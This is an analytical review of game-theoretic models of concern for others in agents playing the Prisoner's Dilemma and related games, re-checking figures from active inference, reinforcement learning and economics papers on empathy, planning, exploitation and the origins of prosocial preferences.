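The players in these calculations already understand the repeated game, but the agents in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) have to learn how it works. Each agent's preferences include no term for its partner's welfare and depend only on its own payoff, which is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating alone, 4 for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection.

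The agents have no separate model of their partner. Each learns a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each outcome in the next round based on the last outcome and the agent's own next move. At first, the agent considers the partner's two moves equally likely in every case. After each round, it increases the count for the transition it just saw by an amount set by a learning rate, η. It then picks the move with the lower expected free energy, looking only one round ahead.

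When two identical agents played without any randomness, they always ended up cooperating, in three phases:

1. Both defect, because defecting seems to offer an even chance of the best outcome. They keep seeing mutual defection, and the expected benefit of defecting falls.
2. At a critical time, both try cooperating. They have not yet learned what follows mutual cooperation, so they are tempted to defect again, and they switch back and forth.
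3. At a second critical time, they have learned that defecting after mutual cooperation leads to mutual defection. From then on they always cooperate.

Demekas and colleagues derived approximate formulas for both critical times. In these formulas, the times are inversely proportional to the learning rate η, so doubling η halves them. With η = 0.3, the formula gives about round 9 for the first switch.

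The first switch to cooperation is surprising, since an agent that tries cooperating expects an average payoff of 2, the same as it gets from mutual defection. Any remaining chance that the partner cooperates makes defecting better on payoffs alone. The agent switches because the risk term in its expected free energy also rewards uncertain outcomes, and after many rounds of mutual defection, the outcome of cooperating is more uncertain than that of defecting. By this report's arithmetic, the agent switches once it gives the partner less than about a 14% chance of cooperating. An agent with the same beliefs that only maximised its expected payoff would keep defecting. Demekas and colleagues describe their model as leaving out information-seeking, by which they mean learning about the transition table, but this other incentive to explore remains. Once the agents have cooperated with each other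 a few times, the payoffs are enough to keep them cooperating.

After the agents had settled into cooperation, Demekas and colleagues turned off learning in one and paired it with a partner that moved at random. The agent cooperated after rounds in which both players had made the same move and defected otherwise. This strategy is called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift.

The agents don't plan for later rounds, so they can't anticipate later retaliation. Each learns that its own move and its partner's move in the same round are correlated. The moves are correlated because the two agents are identical and always make the same choice. This isn't reciprocity, because neither agent is responding to the other.

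Different learning rates break this symmetry because the faster learner tries cooperating while the slower one is still defecting. The faster learner gets the worst outcome and becomes less inclined to try again, while the slower one gets the best outcome and becomes more inclined to defect. If the two never happen to cooperate in the same round, they stay in mutual defection. Pairs with similar learning rates generally did better, but the combinations that led to cooperation formed a complicated pattern. Adding randomness to the agents' choices helped because both sometimes cooperated by chance. With unequal learning rates or random choices, agents also learned other strategies, including unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation and variations on tit-for-tat.

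Even where the agents did learn Pavlov, the strategy offers little protection against a self-interested partner. A player who defects against Pavlov gets 4 and then 2, for a total of 6, the same as from two rounds of mutual cooperation. (The totals are also equal with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.) A player who values earlier payoffs even slightly more than later ones therefore does better by defecting.

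### Planning several rounds ahead

Albarracin and colleagues gave their agents concern for the partner and the ability to plan. The planning horizon H is the number of rounds an agent simulates. An agent with H = 3 considers all eight sequences of three moves, predicts the partner's response at each step, and scores each sequence.

Against tit-for-tat, planning one extra round raised the cooperation rate of an agent with λ = 0.3 from 47.0% of rounds (H = 1) to 94.7% (H = 2).

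The figure for H = 1 is close to one half because this agent prefers to do the opposite of what it expects from its partner. After it cooperates, it expects tit-for-tat to cooperate and prefers to defect. After it defects, it expects tit-for-tat to defect and prefers to cooperate. With accurate forecasts and a precision of 4, it would cooperate in exactly half of the rounds.

At H = 2, the agent can take into account that its current move determines the partner's next move. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers its score by 0.5 in the current round. In the next round, its best score is 3.5 if the partner cooperates and 1.5 if the partner defects, and this difference of 2 easily outweighs the loss of 0.5.

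A planner that looks two rounds ahead would cooperate with tit-for-tat even without concern for others (λ = 0). Cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. The best plan ends in a defection, but the agent makes only the first move before planning again, so it keeps postponing the defection. This differs from backward induction, in which the last round eventually arrives.

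When two agents with the same λ played each other, planning slightly reduced cooperation, the opposite of its effect against tit-for-tat. At λ = 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 52.9% at H = 1 to 46.1% at H = 3. The effects differ because the planner predicts different responses from the two kinds of partner. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, but a partner with a fixed λ acts mostly on its own values, so defecting now hardly changes how it behaves later. The planner therefore has little to gain from cooperating now to encourage its partner to cooperate later.

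Albarracin and colleagues conclude in the revised paper that planning is "motivationally neutral", meaning that it strengthens whatever consequences the agent's model of its partner contains. The results against tit-for-tat support this. The small drop between equal agents probably has a simpler cause.

### Whether foresight needs more empathy

The first version of the paper drew the much bolder conclusion that planning further ahead reduced cooperation at moderate levels of concern. When λ was 0.3, cooperation fell from 78.2% at H = 1 to 59.7% at H = 3. The λ needed for 80% mutual cooperation rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Albarracin and colleagues attributed this to the temptation to defect compounding over the simulated rounds, which they compared with backward induction. They warned that more capable AI systems might cooperate less unless their concern for others also increased.

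The trouble is that the agents scored a plan by its average over the H rounds, not its total. Suppose the agent's first move doesn't affect what it expects from its partner later. The later rounds then look the same whether the agent cooperates or defects now, and they drop out of the comparison. There is nothing to compound, since an agent can plan to defect later whatever it does first. All that remains is the gain from cooperating in the current round, divided by H:

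P(cooperate) = σ( (β/H) × gain )

An agent with a precision of 4 and a horizon of 2 is therefore equivalent to an agent with a precision of 2. The longer horizon makes its choices more random but doesn't strengthen its preference for defecting.

We can check this against the reported figures. The first version's agents expected their partners to defect almost every time, so the gain from cooperating is 5λ − 1, or 0.5 at λ = 0.3. The calculated columns below are this report's own arithmetic, which treats the two agents' choices as independent.

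| Horizon at λ = 0.3 | First version | Revised paper, varied payoffs | Calculated, one agent plans | Calculated, both plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.782 | 0.78 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.66 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| 3 | 0.597 | 0.60 | 0.582 | 0.437 |
| 4 | – | 0.56 | 0.548 | 0.387 |

The division reproduces the figures well if only one agent plans ahead and the other keeps a horizon of 1. If both planned, cooperation would have fallen much further. The revised paper does mention "mixed-horizon dyads", which fits. (Its column comes from the simplified runs with different payoff tables, here the standard one.)

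The same calculation comes within about 0.01 of every figure for H = 2 and H = 3 at the five values of λ other than 0.3 in the first version's table. It also explains why planning slightly raised cooperation at λ = 0.1, from 1.4% to 3.8%, and made no difference at λ = 0.2. Noise moves the probability of cooperating towards one half, so it increases cooperation in agents that mostly defect, decreases it in agents that mostly cooperate, and has no effect on agents that are already indifferent. If temptation had compounded, cooperation should have fallen at λ = 0.1 as well.

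The remaining drop in the revised results looks similar. With accurate forecasts, one planner and scores divided by H, mutual cooperation at λ = 0.4 should fall from about 0.55 to 0.47. In the simulations, it fell from 0.529 to 0.461. This suggests that these runs still averaged the scores, and that foresight explains little of the drop. A fair test would add up the scores, or multiply the precision by H, and check whether any effect remained.

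Researchers have also tested whether language models trained to reason at length before answering cooperate less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, with a choice between a group with sanctions and one without. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the human participants' 18.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and in 69% of its decisions it gave 5 or fewer. All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. The difference in contributions is weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation, because the models differ in many other ways. In o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the reasoning setting increased, although the last figure comes from a single run and the group's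 payoffs fell. The experiments date from early 2025, and the models are now several generations old.

### Where each route works

Concern, reciprocity and enforcement depend on different features of a situation. In the table, players in the first column have λ above 0.4, and players in the other two are self-interested.

| Situation | Concern | Reciprocity | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single round | Works | Fails | Works if a penalty can follow |
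| A known last round | Works | Unravels | Works if a penalty can follow the last round |
| Anonymous partners who change each round | Works | Fails | Works if someone can see who defected |
| Occasional mistakes | Recovers quickly | Depends on the strategy | Penalises some accidents |

Concern for others produces cooperation even in a one-round game or the last round of a repeated game, because it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. For the same reason, it doesn't protect an agent from a partner that always defects.

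Anonymity hinders reciprocity more than enforcement, because reciprocity requires a player to recognise a partner and remember what it did. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, players received new identifiers every round but could still punish a free rider in the same round, once they saw the contributions. Reputation would help reciprocity by letting players know how a stranger had behaved. Albarracin and colleagues expect reputation to reduce the concern for others that cooperation requires, but have not tested this.

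Mistakes do the most damage under the strictest forms of reciprocity. Under permanent punishment, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Two tit-for-tat players do little better over a long game. Each mistake moves them between mutual cooperation, alternating defection and mutual defection, and over time they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average payoff is 2.25, the same as if both chose every move by coin toss. Two Pavlov players recover in two rounds, because after a mistake both defect once and then return to cooperation.

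Another solution is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. If it forgives too often, its partner can gain by defecting. When players are self-interested and very patient, a player who defects once gains 2 but loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates, so the strategy can forgive at most a third of defections. Concern for the partner raises this limit. At λ = 0.3, the player gains only 0.5 by defecting and loses 1.5 if the partner retaliates, so the strategy can forgive up to two thirds of defections.

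## Exploitation and concern that depends on the partner

An agent with a fixed λ above 0.4 keeps cooperating after every defection. This helps after a mistake, but it harms the agent when its partner intends to keep defecting. Albarracin and colleagues measured this harm by pairing agents with unequal concern.

### One-sided concern

When an agent with λ = 0.6 played 100 rounds against a self-interested partner, it cooperated in almost every round while the partner defected. Over 25 runs, it scored an average of 4.99 points per round less than its partner. The gap was the same when the partner also used partner inference.

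The paper reports an "exploitability" of 1.00 for both pairings, where exploitability is the difference between the two agents' cooperation rates. This measure adds no information beyond the payoff gap, because the players' payoffs differ only when one cooperates alone, and then by 5. The average payoff gap is therefore always five times the difference in cooperation rates.

The gap also overstates what the agent loses. If it had defected, it would have earned 1 instead of 0, so it loses about one point a round by being exploited. The other four points of the gap are what the partner gains over mutual defection. At λ = 0.6, the agent scores lone cooperation at 5 × 0.6 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so by its own scoring being exploited is no worse.

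Across many pairings, the payoff gap grew fairly steadily with the difference between the two agents' λ. The difference probably matters less than whether each agent's λ is above 0.4, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. At a precision of 4, the formulas give a gap of about 0.6 points between agents with λ = 0.9 and 0.5, but nearly 5 points between agents with λ = 0.5 and 0.1, although λ differs by 0.4 in both pairs. A caring agent is therefore fairly safe with a much less caring partner, as long as the partner cares enough to cooperate.

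### Why a better forecast doesn't help

In a separate test, an agent with λ = 0.6 and partner inference played ten runs of 100 rounds against each of several fixed strategies. It cooperated in 97% to 100% of rounds whatever the strategy. Only tit-for-tat produced a good result for both players, with 2.98 points each per round. Against a partner that always defected, the agent earned 0.00 points per round and the partner earned 5.00.

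The agent predicted these defections almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.001. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives a probability of one half scores 0.25.

The forecast didn't help because the gain from cooperating is 5λ − p − 1, which is 2 − p at λ = 0.6. Whatever the agent believes about its partner, the gain is between 1 and 2, so it cooperates. Learning that the partner defects actually doubles the gain:

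| Partner's move | Effect of cooperating on own payoff | Effect on partner's payoff | Weighted gain at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −2 | +3 | −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 |
| Defects | −1 | +4 | −0.4 + 2.4 = 2 |

When the agent cooperates with a defector, the defector gets 5 points instead of 1, and the agent counts this gain in favour of cooperating. At a precision of 4, the agent would defect by accident in 1.8% of rounds against a cooperator but in only 0.03% against a defector, so it would cooperate slightly more reliably with a partner that exploits it.

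In the Chicken range, between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, predicting its partner better makes an agent easier to exploit. At λ = 0.3, it cooperates in 12% of rounds if it is sure its partner will cooperate, and in 88% if it is sure its partner will defect.

Planning further ahead doesn't help against an unconditional defector either. Withholding cooperation could improve later outcomes only if the partner responded to it, and this partner always defects.

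These results depend on the payoffs. With R at 4 and P at 2, an agent with a fixed λ of 0.3 cooperates when it expects its partner to cooperate and defects when it expects defection, so an accurate forecast does protect it from exploitation. The evolutionary model of Salahshour and Couzin has a similar divide. Where cooperating with defectors takes less concern than cooperating with cooperators, players who punish altruists and reward selfishness persist alongside unconditional cooperators and defectors. Where the order is reversed, players who reward altruists and punish selfishness replace them. But an agent whose λ is above both thresholds can be exploited under either set of payoffs.

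### Letting concern vary

Albarracin and colleagues propose letting the agent's own concern, λᵢ, rise or fall with the partner's concern, λⱼ, which the particle filter already estimates. They call this a natural next step but have not implemented it. As of early October 2026, nobody else appears to have published an implementation.

They mention ongoing work in their group on a λ that depends on the agent's own resources. Such an agent might stop cooperating as exploitation used up its resources. It might also stop cooperating with a kind partner after losses unrelated to that partner.

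With the standard payoffs, λᵢ has to stay above 0.4 to sustain cooperation with a cooperator and fall below 0.2 to end cooperation with a defector. If growing suspicion lowers λᵢ only from 0.6 to 0.3, the result is worse than keeping it above 0.4 or dropping it below 0.2, because the agent starts defecting if its partner is a cooperator and keeps cooperating if its partner is a defector. A gradual reduction would hurt good partners first, so a sharp switch seems safer.

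Concern for a defector doesn't have to fall to zero. At a precision of 4, an agent with λ = 0.1 cooperates with a known defector in about 12% of rounds, compared with 2% at λ = 0. In other situations, it would still help this partner whenever the benefit was more than nine times the cost.

The harder problem is estimating λⱼ. The filter can't distinguish concern from a plain inclination to cooperate from moves alone, and tit-for-tat cooperates with cooperators without any concern. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) argues that players outside the laboratory rarely know exactly how altruistic each other are, and examines how this uncertainty affects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

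An agent could avoid the problem by responding to its own payoffs. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained agents that decide whether to cooperate based only on their past rewards. They designed the approach for games in which a player can't fully see what its partner does. An agent using it would easily detect the exploitation described above, since it would earn 0 a round instead of 3. They also point out that the approach is limited because bad results don't always come from bad intentions.

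### Levine's model

Economists have worked out a version of concern that depends on the partner. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each player a weight of 1 on their own payoff and this weight on the other player's:

weight = (aᵢ + w aⱼ) / (1 + w)

Here aᵢ is the player's own altruism and aⱼ is the other player's. Both are between −1 and 1, and negative values mean spite. w, from 0 to 1, is how much the other player's altruism matters. (Levine writes it as λ, which has a different meaning here.) At w = 0 the weight does not depend on the other player's altruism, and at w = 1 both players' altruism counts equally. Players don't know each other's altruism, so they infer it from what the other does.

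Levine added w because fixed weights couldn't explain how people play the ultimatum game. He pooled data from the last round of ten-round experiments in four countries. When dividing $10, about 28% of proposers demanded around $5 for themselves, 52% around $6 and 20% around $7 or more. Responders accepted these demands in 100%, 82% and 65% of cases. He treated the three groups of proposers as altruistic, normal and spiteful, and assumed that responders came from the same population.

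An acceptance rate of 65% for the $7 demand implies that some normal players accept and others refuse, so they must be indifferent between the two. With a fixed weight b, this means 3 + 7b = 0, or b = −3/7. But a player this spiteful would expect a score of 3.71 from demanding $7 and 3.43 from demanding $6, and so would demand $7, whereas the normal group demanded $6.

A positive w resolves the contradiction. Setting w = 0.45 let Levine fit the data with altruism of −0.90 for the spiteful group and −0.22 for the normal group. Normal players are then only mildly spiteful towards each other, but the weight they put on a spiteful proposer's payoff drops to −0.43, which is low enough to make them indifferent between accepting and rejecting the $7 demand.

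Levine then applied these values to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing the larger share of a growing pot or passing. He estimated a value of 0.29 for the altruistic group from the final move and used the earlier moves as a test. Players' choices fell short of the best ones by an average of 1.5 cents per game under his model, and by 14.5 cents if he assumed they were selfish. However, a value of −0.90 for a fifth of the population is hard to believe, and Levine cites another experiment in which players could be spiteful but rarely were.

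In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player needs a weight above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator and above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. (These correspond to λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.2.) The table gives the weight that a very altruistic player, with aᵢ = 0.9, puts on three partners:

| Partner | w = 0 | w = 0.45 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally altruistic, cooperates (aⱼ = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
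| Self-interested, defects (aⱼ = 0) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Spiteful, defects (aⱼ = −0.9) | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The player cooperates in every case except the last in the bottom row. Its concern for the self-interested defector falls, but not enough to stop the player from cooperating.

No other values of a and w solve this. Two equally altruistic players give each other a weight of a, whatever w is, so they need a above 2/3 to cooperate reliably. Such a player gives a self-interested partner a weight of at least a/2, which is above 1/3, but withdrawing from a defector requires a weight below 1/4. With these payoffs, a self-interested player can exploit anyone altruistic enough to cooperate reliably with an equally altruistic partner. The altruistic player can withdraw only if they believe the defector is spiteful, and they get little evidence of that from the game because self-interested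 and spiteful players both defect.

By Levine's estimates, two players from his altruistic group give each other a weight of only 0.29, so even they wouldn't reliably cooperate in a single round of this game.

### Wrong inferences

A sharper rule would protect the agent better but make mistakes more serious. Suppose an agent keeps λ = 0.6 until it thinks its partner is more likely to be self-interested than caring, and then sets λ to 0 for the rest of the game. It considers only these two types and starts with even odds. At a precision of 4, a caring agent defects against a cooperator in 1.8% of rounds, and a self-interested agent does so in almost every round. One defection therefore multiplies the odds that the partner is self-interested by about 56.

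If two such agents meet and one defects by accident in the first round, they stop cooperating within a few rounds:

1. The partner concludes that the agent is probably self-interested, and defects from round 2 onwards.
2. The agent saw its partner cooperate once, so it gives the partner the benefit of the doubt through round 3.
3. After two defections, the agent also withdraws its concern, and from round 4 both defect.

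Each has now concluded that the other is self-interested, although both started with λ = 0.6. The damage lasts because withdrawal is final. If the partner could reconsider, the agent's cooperation in round 2 would outweigh its earlier defection, and both would cooperate again from round 3. With a fixed λ of 0.6, the same accident would have had no lasting effect.

An agent can also guard against this by allowing for mistakes. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), an active inference agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the move played sometimes differs from the one intended. The agent treats its partner's intention as a hidden state and knows how often errors occur, so it can weigh the possibility that a defection was an accident. Albarracin and colleagues' agents see every move as played and can allow for mistakes only through their estimate of the partner's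 precision.

A long record of cooperation creates the opposite danger. In the example, each cooperative move is such strong evidence of the caring type that it takes two defections to cancel it. After ten rounds of cooperation, a partner that turned hostile could defect 20 times before the agent withdrew. A self-interested partner that understood the rule could cooperate in every other round, starting with the first, and earn an average of 4 without losing the agent's concern.

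The example assumes that each partner's concern is fixed. If both agents adjust their concern to each other, λⱼ changes during play and partly reflects the agent's own past behavior. Levine avoids this circularity by basing his weights on each player's fixed underlying altruism rather than on the weight the other player currently applies.

Concern that depends on past behaviour also starts to resemble reciprocity, and Albarracin and colleagues welcome this as a way to connect the two accounts. The two still differ in a known last round, where a self-interested reciprocator defects but an agent that still has λ = 0.6 cooperates. But the agent no longer cares about everyone it meets. It withdraws concern from partners that misread it or that defected for a reason it didn't consider. Anyone who wanted concern to protect the partner, and not just to produce cooperation, would count this as a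 loss.

### Confidence in a partner

An agent might instead respond to a change in its partner by acting less firmly. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, gave an agent a separate level of confidence in its model of each partner and let this level set the precision of its choices. (Shah is also a co-author of the paper on empathy.)

Their agent plays a trust game with four scripted partners: a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter and one that behaves more or less randomly. In each round, the agent has 10 points, chooses a partner and invests between 0 and 5 points. It gets back one and a half times its investment if the partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects. Within a single round, investing therefore gains points on average when the chance of cooperation is above two thirds. Each partner is also trusting, neutral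 or hostile towards the agent, and larger investments tend to make the partner more trusting.

After each response, the agent calculates its surprise, the negative natural log of the probability it had given to that response. If the surprise is below ln 2, the agent predicted better than a coin toss and becomes more confident in its model of that partner. Otherwise it becomes less confident.

Over 30 runs of 200 rounds, the resulting precision had a correlation of −0.660 with surprise and 0.094 with payoff, after controlling for the other signal and the number of encounters. The correlation with surprise is expected because the agent calculates its precision, or confidence, from surprise. The correlation with payoff is not clearly different from zero, so an agent can be very confident about a partner that lowers its score. Confidence also didn't make the agent avoid the exploiter, which it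 chose in 24.4% of rounds, compared with 22.6% for an agent without the mechanism. That difference is small enough to be chance.

Shah and Pashea also tested a betrayal. An exploiter that started out trusting turned hostile at round 31 of 120, and its chance of cooperating fell from 70% to 10%. The agent's confidence from the earlier rounds still affected its choices after the switch, partly because the update rule makes confidence change slowly. Despite this lag, the agent earned 58.2 points more over the game than one without the mechanism.

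Lower confidence can't withdraw concern, because it changes only how strongly the agent acts on its preferences. Shah and Pashea adjust the score of each plan for a given partner like this, where γ is the precision:

adjusted score = average score + γ × (score − average score)

For an agent with λ = 0.6 facing a known defector, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 1, so the average is 2. At γ = 4 the adjusted scores are 6 and −2, and the agent would cooperate in 99.97% of rounds. At γ = 1 they are 3 and 1, and it would cooperate in 88%. At γ = 0 both are 2, and it would choose at random. Reducing the agent's confidence therefore never makes it defect more often than it cooperates.

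In Shah and Pashea's simulations, the agent has no concern for its partner that it could withdraw. Its preferences cover only its own payoff, so expecting the partner to defect already makes investing less attractive.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could regulate λ itself. They expect an agent's predictions to become less reliable when its partner turns hostile, which would reduce its concern. This may happen just after a betrayal, but a partner that always defects is among the easiest to predict once the agent has learned what it is like. In their own test, the Brier score for such a partner was 0.001, so an agent that cared more about predictable partners would care a great deal about this one.

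## Where concern for others could come from

A designer chose the initial weight on concern in all the agents that cooperated out of concern. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that this weight, λ, is "set exogenously rather than arising from the agent's own need dynamics" in their model. Their simulations can therefore show what a given amount of concern does, but not how an agent would come to have it. Letting λ adapt during an interaction would still leave this unexplained, because the agent needs a starting level and a rule for changing it. The main candidates for a deeper source of concern are bodily need, learning and natural selection.

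### Bodily need

Living things have to keep quantities such as temperature and energy within limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked whether agents with such needs would start to look after each other. They used reinforcement learning rather than active inference. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its energy is from the ideal level. Its reward is proportional to the fall in the drive from one step to the next, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

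Their first environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food that the other, the Partner, can't reach. At each step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. An agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. The episode ends if either agent goes hungry for ten steps. The drive is the negative logarithm of a preference probability, which is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. Active inference also expresses preferences this way.

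In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

| Condition | Possessor sees Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not |
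| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the Partner is hungry |

Neither having needs of its own nor seeing that the Partner was hungry led the Possessor to help. This matches Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, in which prediction was separate from concern. But once the Possessor had a reason to help, seeing the Partner's state made its help more accurate.

Yoshida and Man call the coupling affective empathy, but the Possessor's own energy doesn't fall when the Partner's does. The coupling is a weight on the Partner's welfare, equivalent to Edgeworth's sum with s = 0.5, or λ = 1/3. Yoshida and Man chose that weight, and they conclude that agents motivated by self-regulation need an extra term like this before they will help. The experiment therefore shows that having a body is not enough to make an agent help, but it doesn't explain how the coupling could arise.

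Helping also appeared with coupling in two environments where agents move, and did not appear there in the None or Cognitive conditions. In the first, the Partner sits at the left end of a row of five positions and the food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to fetch it and carry it back. In the second, both agents roam a two-dimensional field, and an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other brings it food. Random accidents can also disable an agent. In one sequence from the field, an agent collected a pellet, returned to its immobile partner and fed it, and the partner started moving again.

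Two features of the design made helping unlikely without coupling. First, the Possessor earns reward only when its drive falls, so if it is well fed it loses nothing when the Partner starves, even though this ends the episode for both agents. An agent that earned reward for every step it survived would have had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Second, reciprocity gave the agents little reason to help, because an agent in the field rarely needs rescue after an accident. The chance is 0.0005 per step, or about 5% over the next 100 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the agents give little weight to anything much later.

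Helpers also gave up little. In the first environment, a well-fed Possessor that passes food runs a 10% risk of being hungry for one step, while a hungry Partner gets about ten steps of high energy. A weight of about 0.01 should therefore make feeding worthwhile. Yoshida and Man tried only 0.5, so we can infer little from their results about how strong a coupling would have to be where helpers give up more, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

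### Whether care needs something at stake

Man also co-wrote a 2023 article in *Science Robotics* with Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and others. They make the stronger claim that artificial agents need vulnerability of their own, as well as empathy, if people are to rely on them not to do harm. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college explains the reasoning by comparing AI with human sociopaths, who feel little concern for other people's pain. AI feels none, and it also lacks the fear for itself that restrains a sociopath. Developers have mostly taught language models to predict emotions and perform suitable responses, which does not solve this problem. On this view, care is stable only in an agent that can itself be harmed, because only such an agent can connect another's distress to its own vulnerability.

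The simulations don't support the claim that vulnerability is necessary. Albarracin and colleagues' agents have no body and nothing to lose except points, yet pairs with λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. A defender of the claim could answer that λ is stable only because the program never changes it, and that a weight not based on vulnerability might not last through further learning. That is a fair reply, but Yoshida and Man's coupling is also fixed, and nobody has shown that a coupling between two vulnerable agents would last any better. To test the claim, Yoshida and Man would need a condition in which the Possessor has no needs and only the Partner's drive counts, and the Possessor would probably still pass all the food.

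Vulnerability also gives an agent reasons to protect itself, and these can conflict with the interests of those around it. In the None condition, a Possessor with needs of its own let its Partner starve. People with psychopathic traits have bodies, feel pain and can die, so vulnerability doesn't guarantee concern in humans either.

### Generosity for the sake of approval

Prosser, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy*, used active inference to model two psychopathic traits, lack of remorse and self-aggrandisement. They started from a theory in psychotherapy that both traits protect a person from deep feelings of shame and worthlessness.

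Their simulated agent makes 16 choices between keeping a sum of money and donating it to charity. It has eight levels of wealth and two levels of self-worth, "charitable" and "mean". It starts out poor but believing it is charitable. Donating lowers its wealth and keeps it charitable, while keeping the money does the opposite. The agent observes its wealth and whether others approve of it. It prefers being rich to being poor and approval to disapproval, and these preferences stay the same throughout.

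Prosser and colleagues varied two precisions. The first is how reliably approval reflects the agent's self-worth. If approval is worth 4 units more than disapproval, being charitable instead of mean is worth 4 units when the feedback is always right, 2 when it is right three times in four, and nothing when it is right half the time. As this precision fell, the agent donated less and became richer. The second precision is how stable the agent's self-worth remains whatever it does. When feedback was unreliable and self-worth was stable, the agent kept the money and still believed that it was charitable. Prosser and colleagues interpret a lack of remorse combined with self-aggrandisement in this way.

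The model contains no term for anyone else's welfare. Even the agent that donates most does so for approval, so its λ is zero. Its generosity disappears when it stops trusting the feedback, even though its preferences haven't changed. An agent with λ = 0.6 would not have this reason to stop. The simulation is only an illustration of psychopathy, because Prosser and colleagues did not fit it to patients' behaviour. They show that changes in precision are sufficient to produce selfish choices, but an agent indifferent to approval would also make those choices.

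### Learning values through choice

Prosser and colleagues suggest that learning makes such traits permanent, for example when a person's social circle rewards those traits. Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues (2023), in *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment*, hope that learning can also make kinder values permanent. They propose an active inference agent that starts with nearly flat preferences, so that all states seem about equally good, and explores widely. Its choices change its preferences, which then influence its next choices. Some tendencies may become so dominant that later experience is unlikely to alter them. Safron and colleagues call these "value cores" and think that some would become the agent's final values, meaning things it wants for their own sake.

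The agent would develop concern for people by living among them. It would learn what they value by simulating how they see a situation and by pursuing shared goals with them, much as children absorb a culture. Safron and colleagues also suggest settings modelled on serotonin. These would make the agent hold its beliefs less firmly, including beliefs about the boundary between itself and the world, and so make bonding easier.

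All of this is a proposal, and the chapter reports no simulation results, although its subtitle begins with "Simulating". It promises simulations "in the months to come" in which prosocial personalities form and stabilise, and it calls the idea of value cores "presently under-specified".

Self-reinforcement can make an agent's values stable without making them generous, as a toy example much simpler than active inference agents shows. Suppose an agent can share or keep, and starts with one point of preference for each. It chooses with probabilities proportional to the points, then adds a point to whatever it chose. If it shares the first time, its chance of sharing again is 2/3, and after ten shares in a row it is 11/12. Over a long life its rate of sharing settles down, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Starting with three points for sharing and one for keeping raises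 the average rate from 1/2 to 3/4. The content of the agent's values comes from the starting point, luck and whatever the surroundings reward.

Safron and colleagues partly accept this. They hope their design will prevent a failure that worries AI safety researchers, in which training for one objective produces a system that pursues another. They argue that every level of an active inference agent minimises the same thing, prediction error. But an agent that expects to share and an agent that expects to keep everything both minimise prediction error. Safron and colleagues concede that a single objective doesn't ensure prosocial preferences, and they rely on a well-designed curriculum and favourable conditions to produce them. Whoever designs the curriculum would then be doing what Albarracin and colleagues do when they set λ.

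### Selection when types are visible

Natural selection is the most promising place to look for the origin of concern for others because it has no designer. Economists who study the evolution of preferences distinguish a player's preferences, which determine its choices, from the material payoffs of those choices, which determine how common each type of player becomes. An altruist values its partner's payoff, but that payoff increases the number of altruists only if the partner is also an altruist.

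The Prisoner's Dilemma with R raised to 4 and P to 2 makes a convenient example, because a player with λ = 0.3 then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Suppose 60% of a population are carers of this kind and the rest are self-interested. Suppose also that two carers who recognise each other both cooperate. The average payoffs are then:

| Situation | Carers | Self-interested players |
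|---|---|---|
| Types visible, random partners | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Types hidden, random partners | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Types hidden, everyone meets their own type | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When types are visible, carers cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, so nobody exploits them. When types are hidden and partners are random, carers still cooperate while they are the majority, because each partner is more likely than not to be another carer. Self-interested players exploit this and become more common. Once carers fall below half of the population, they expect to meet a defector and stop cooperating. Everyone then earns 2, so selection no longer favors either type, and some carers may remain in the population without ever acting on their concern.

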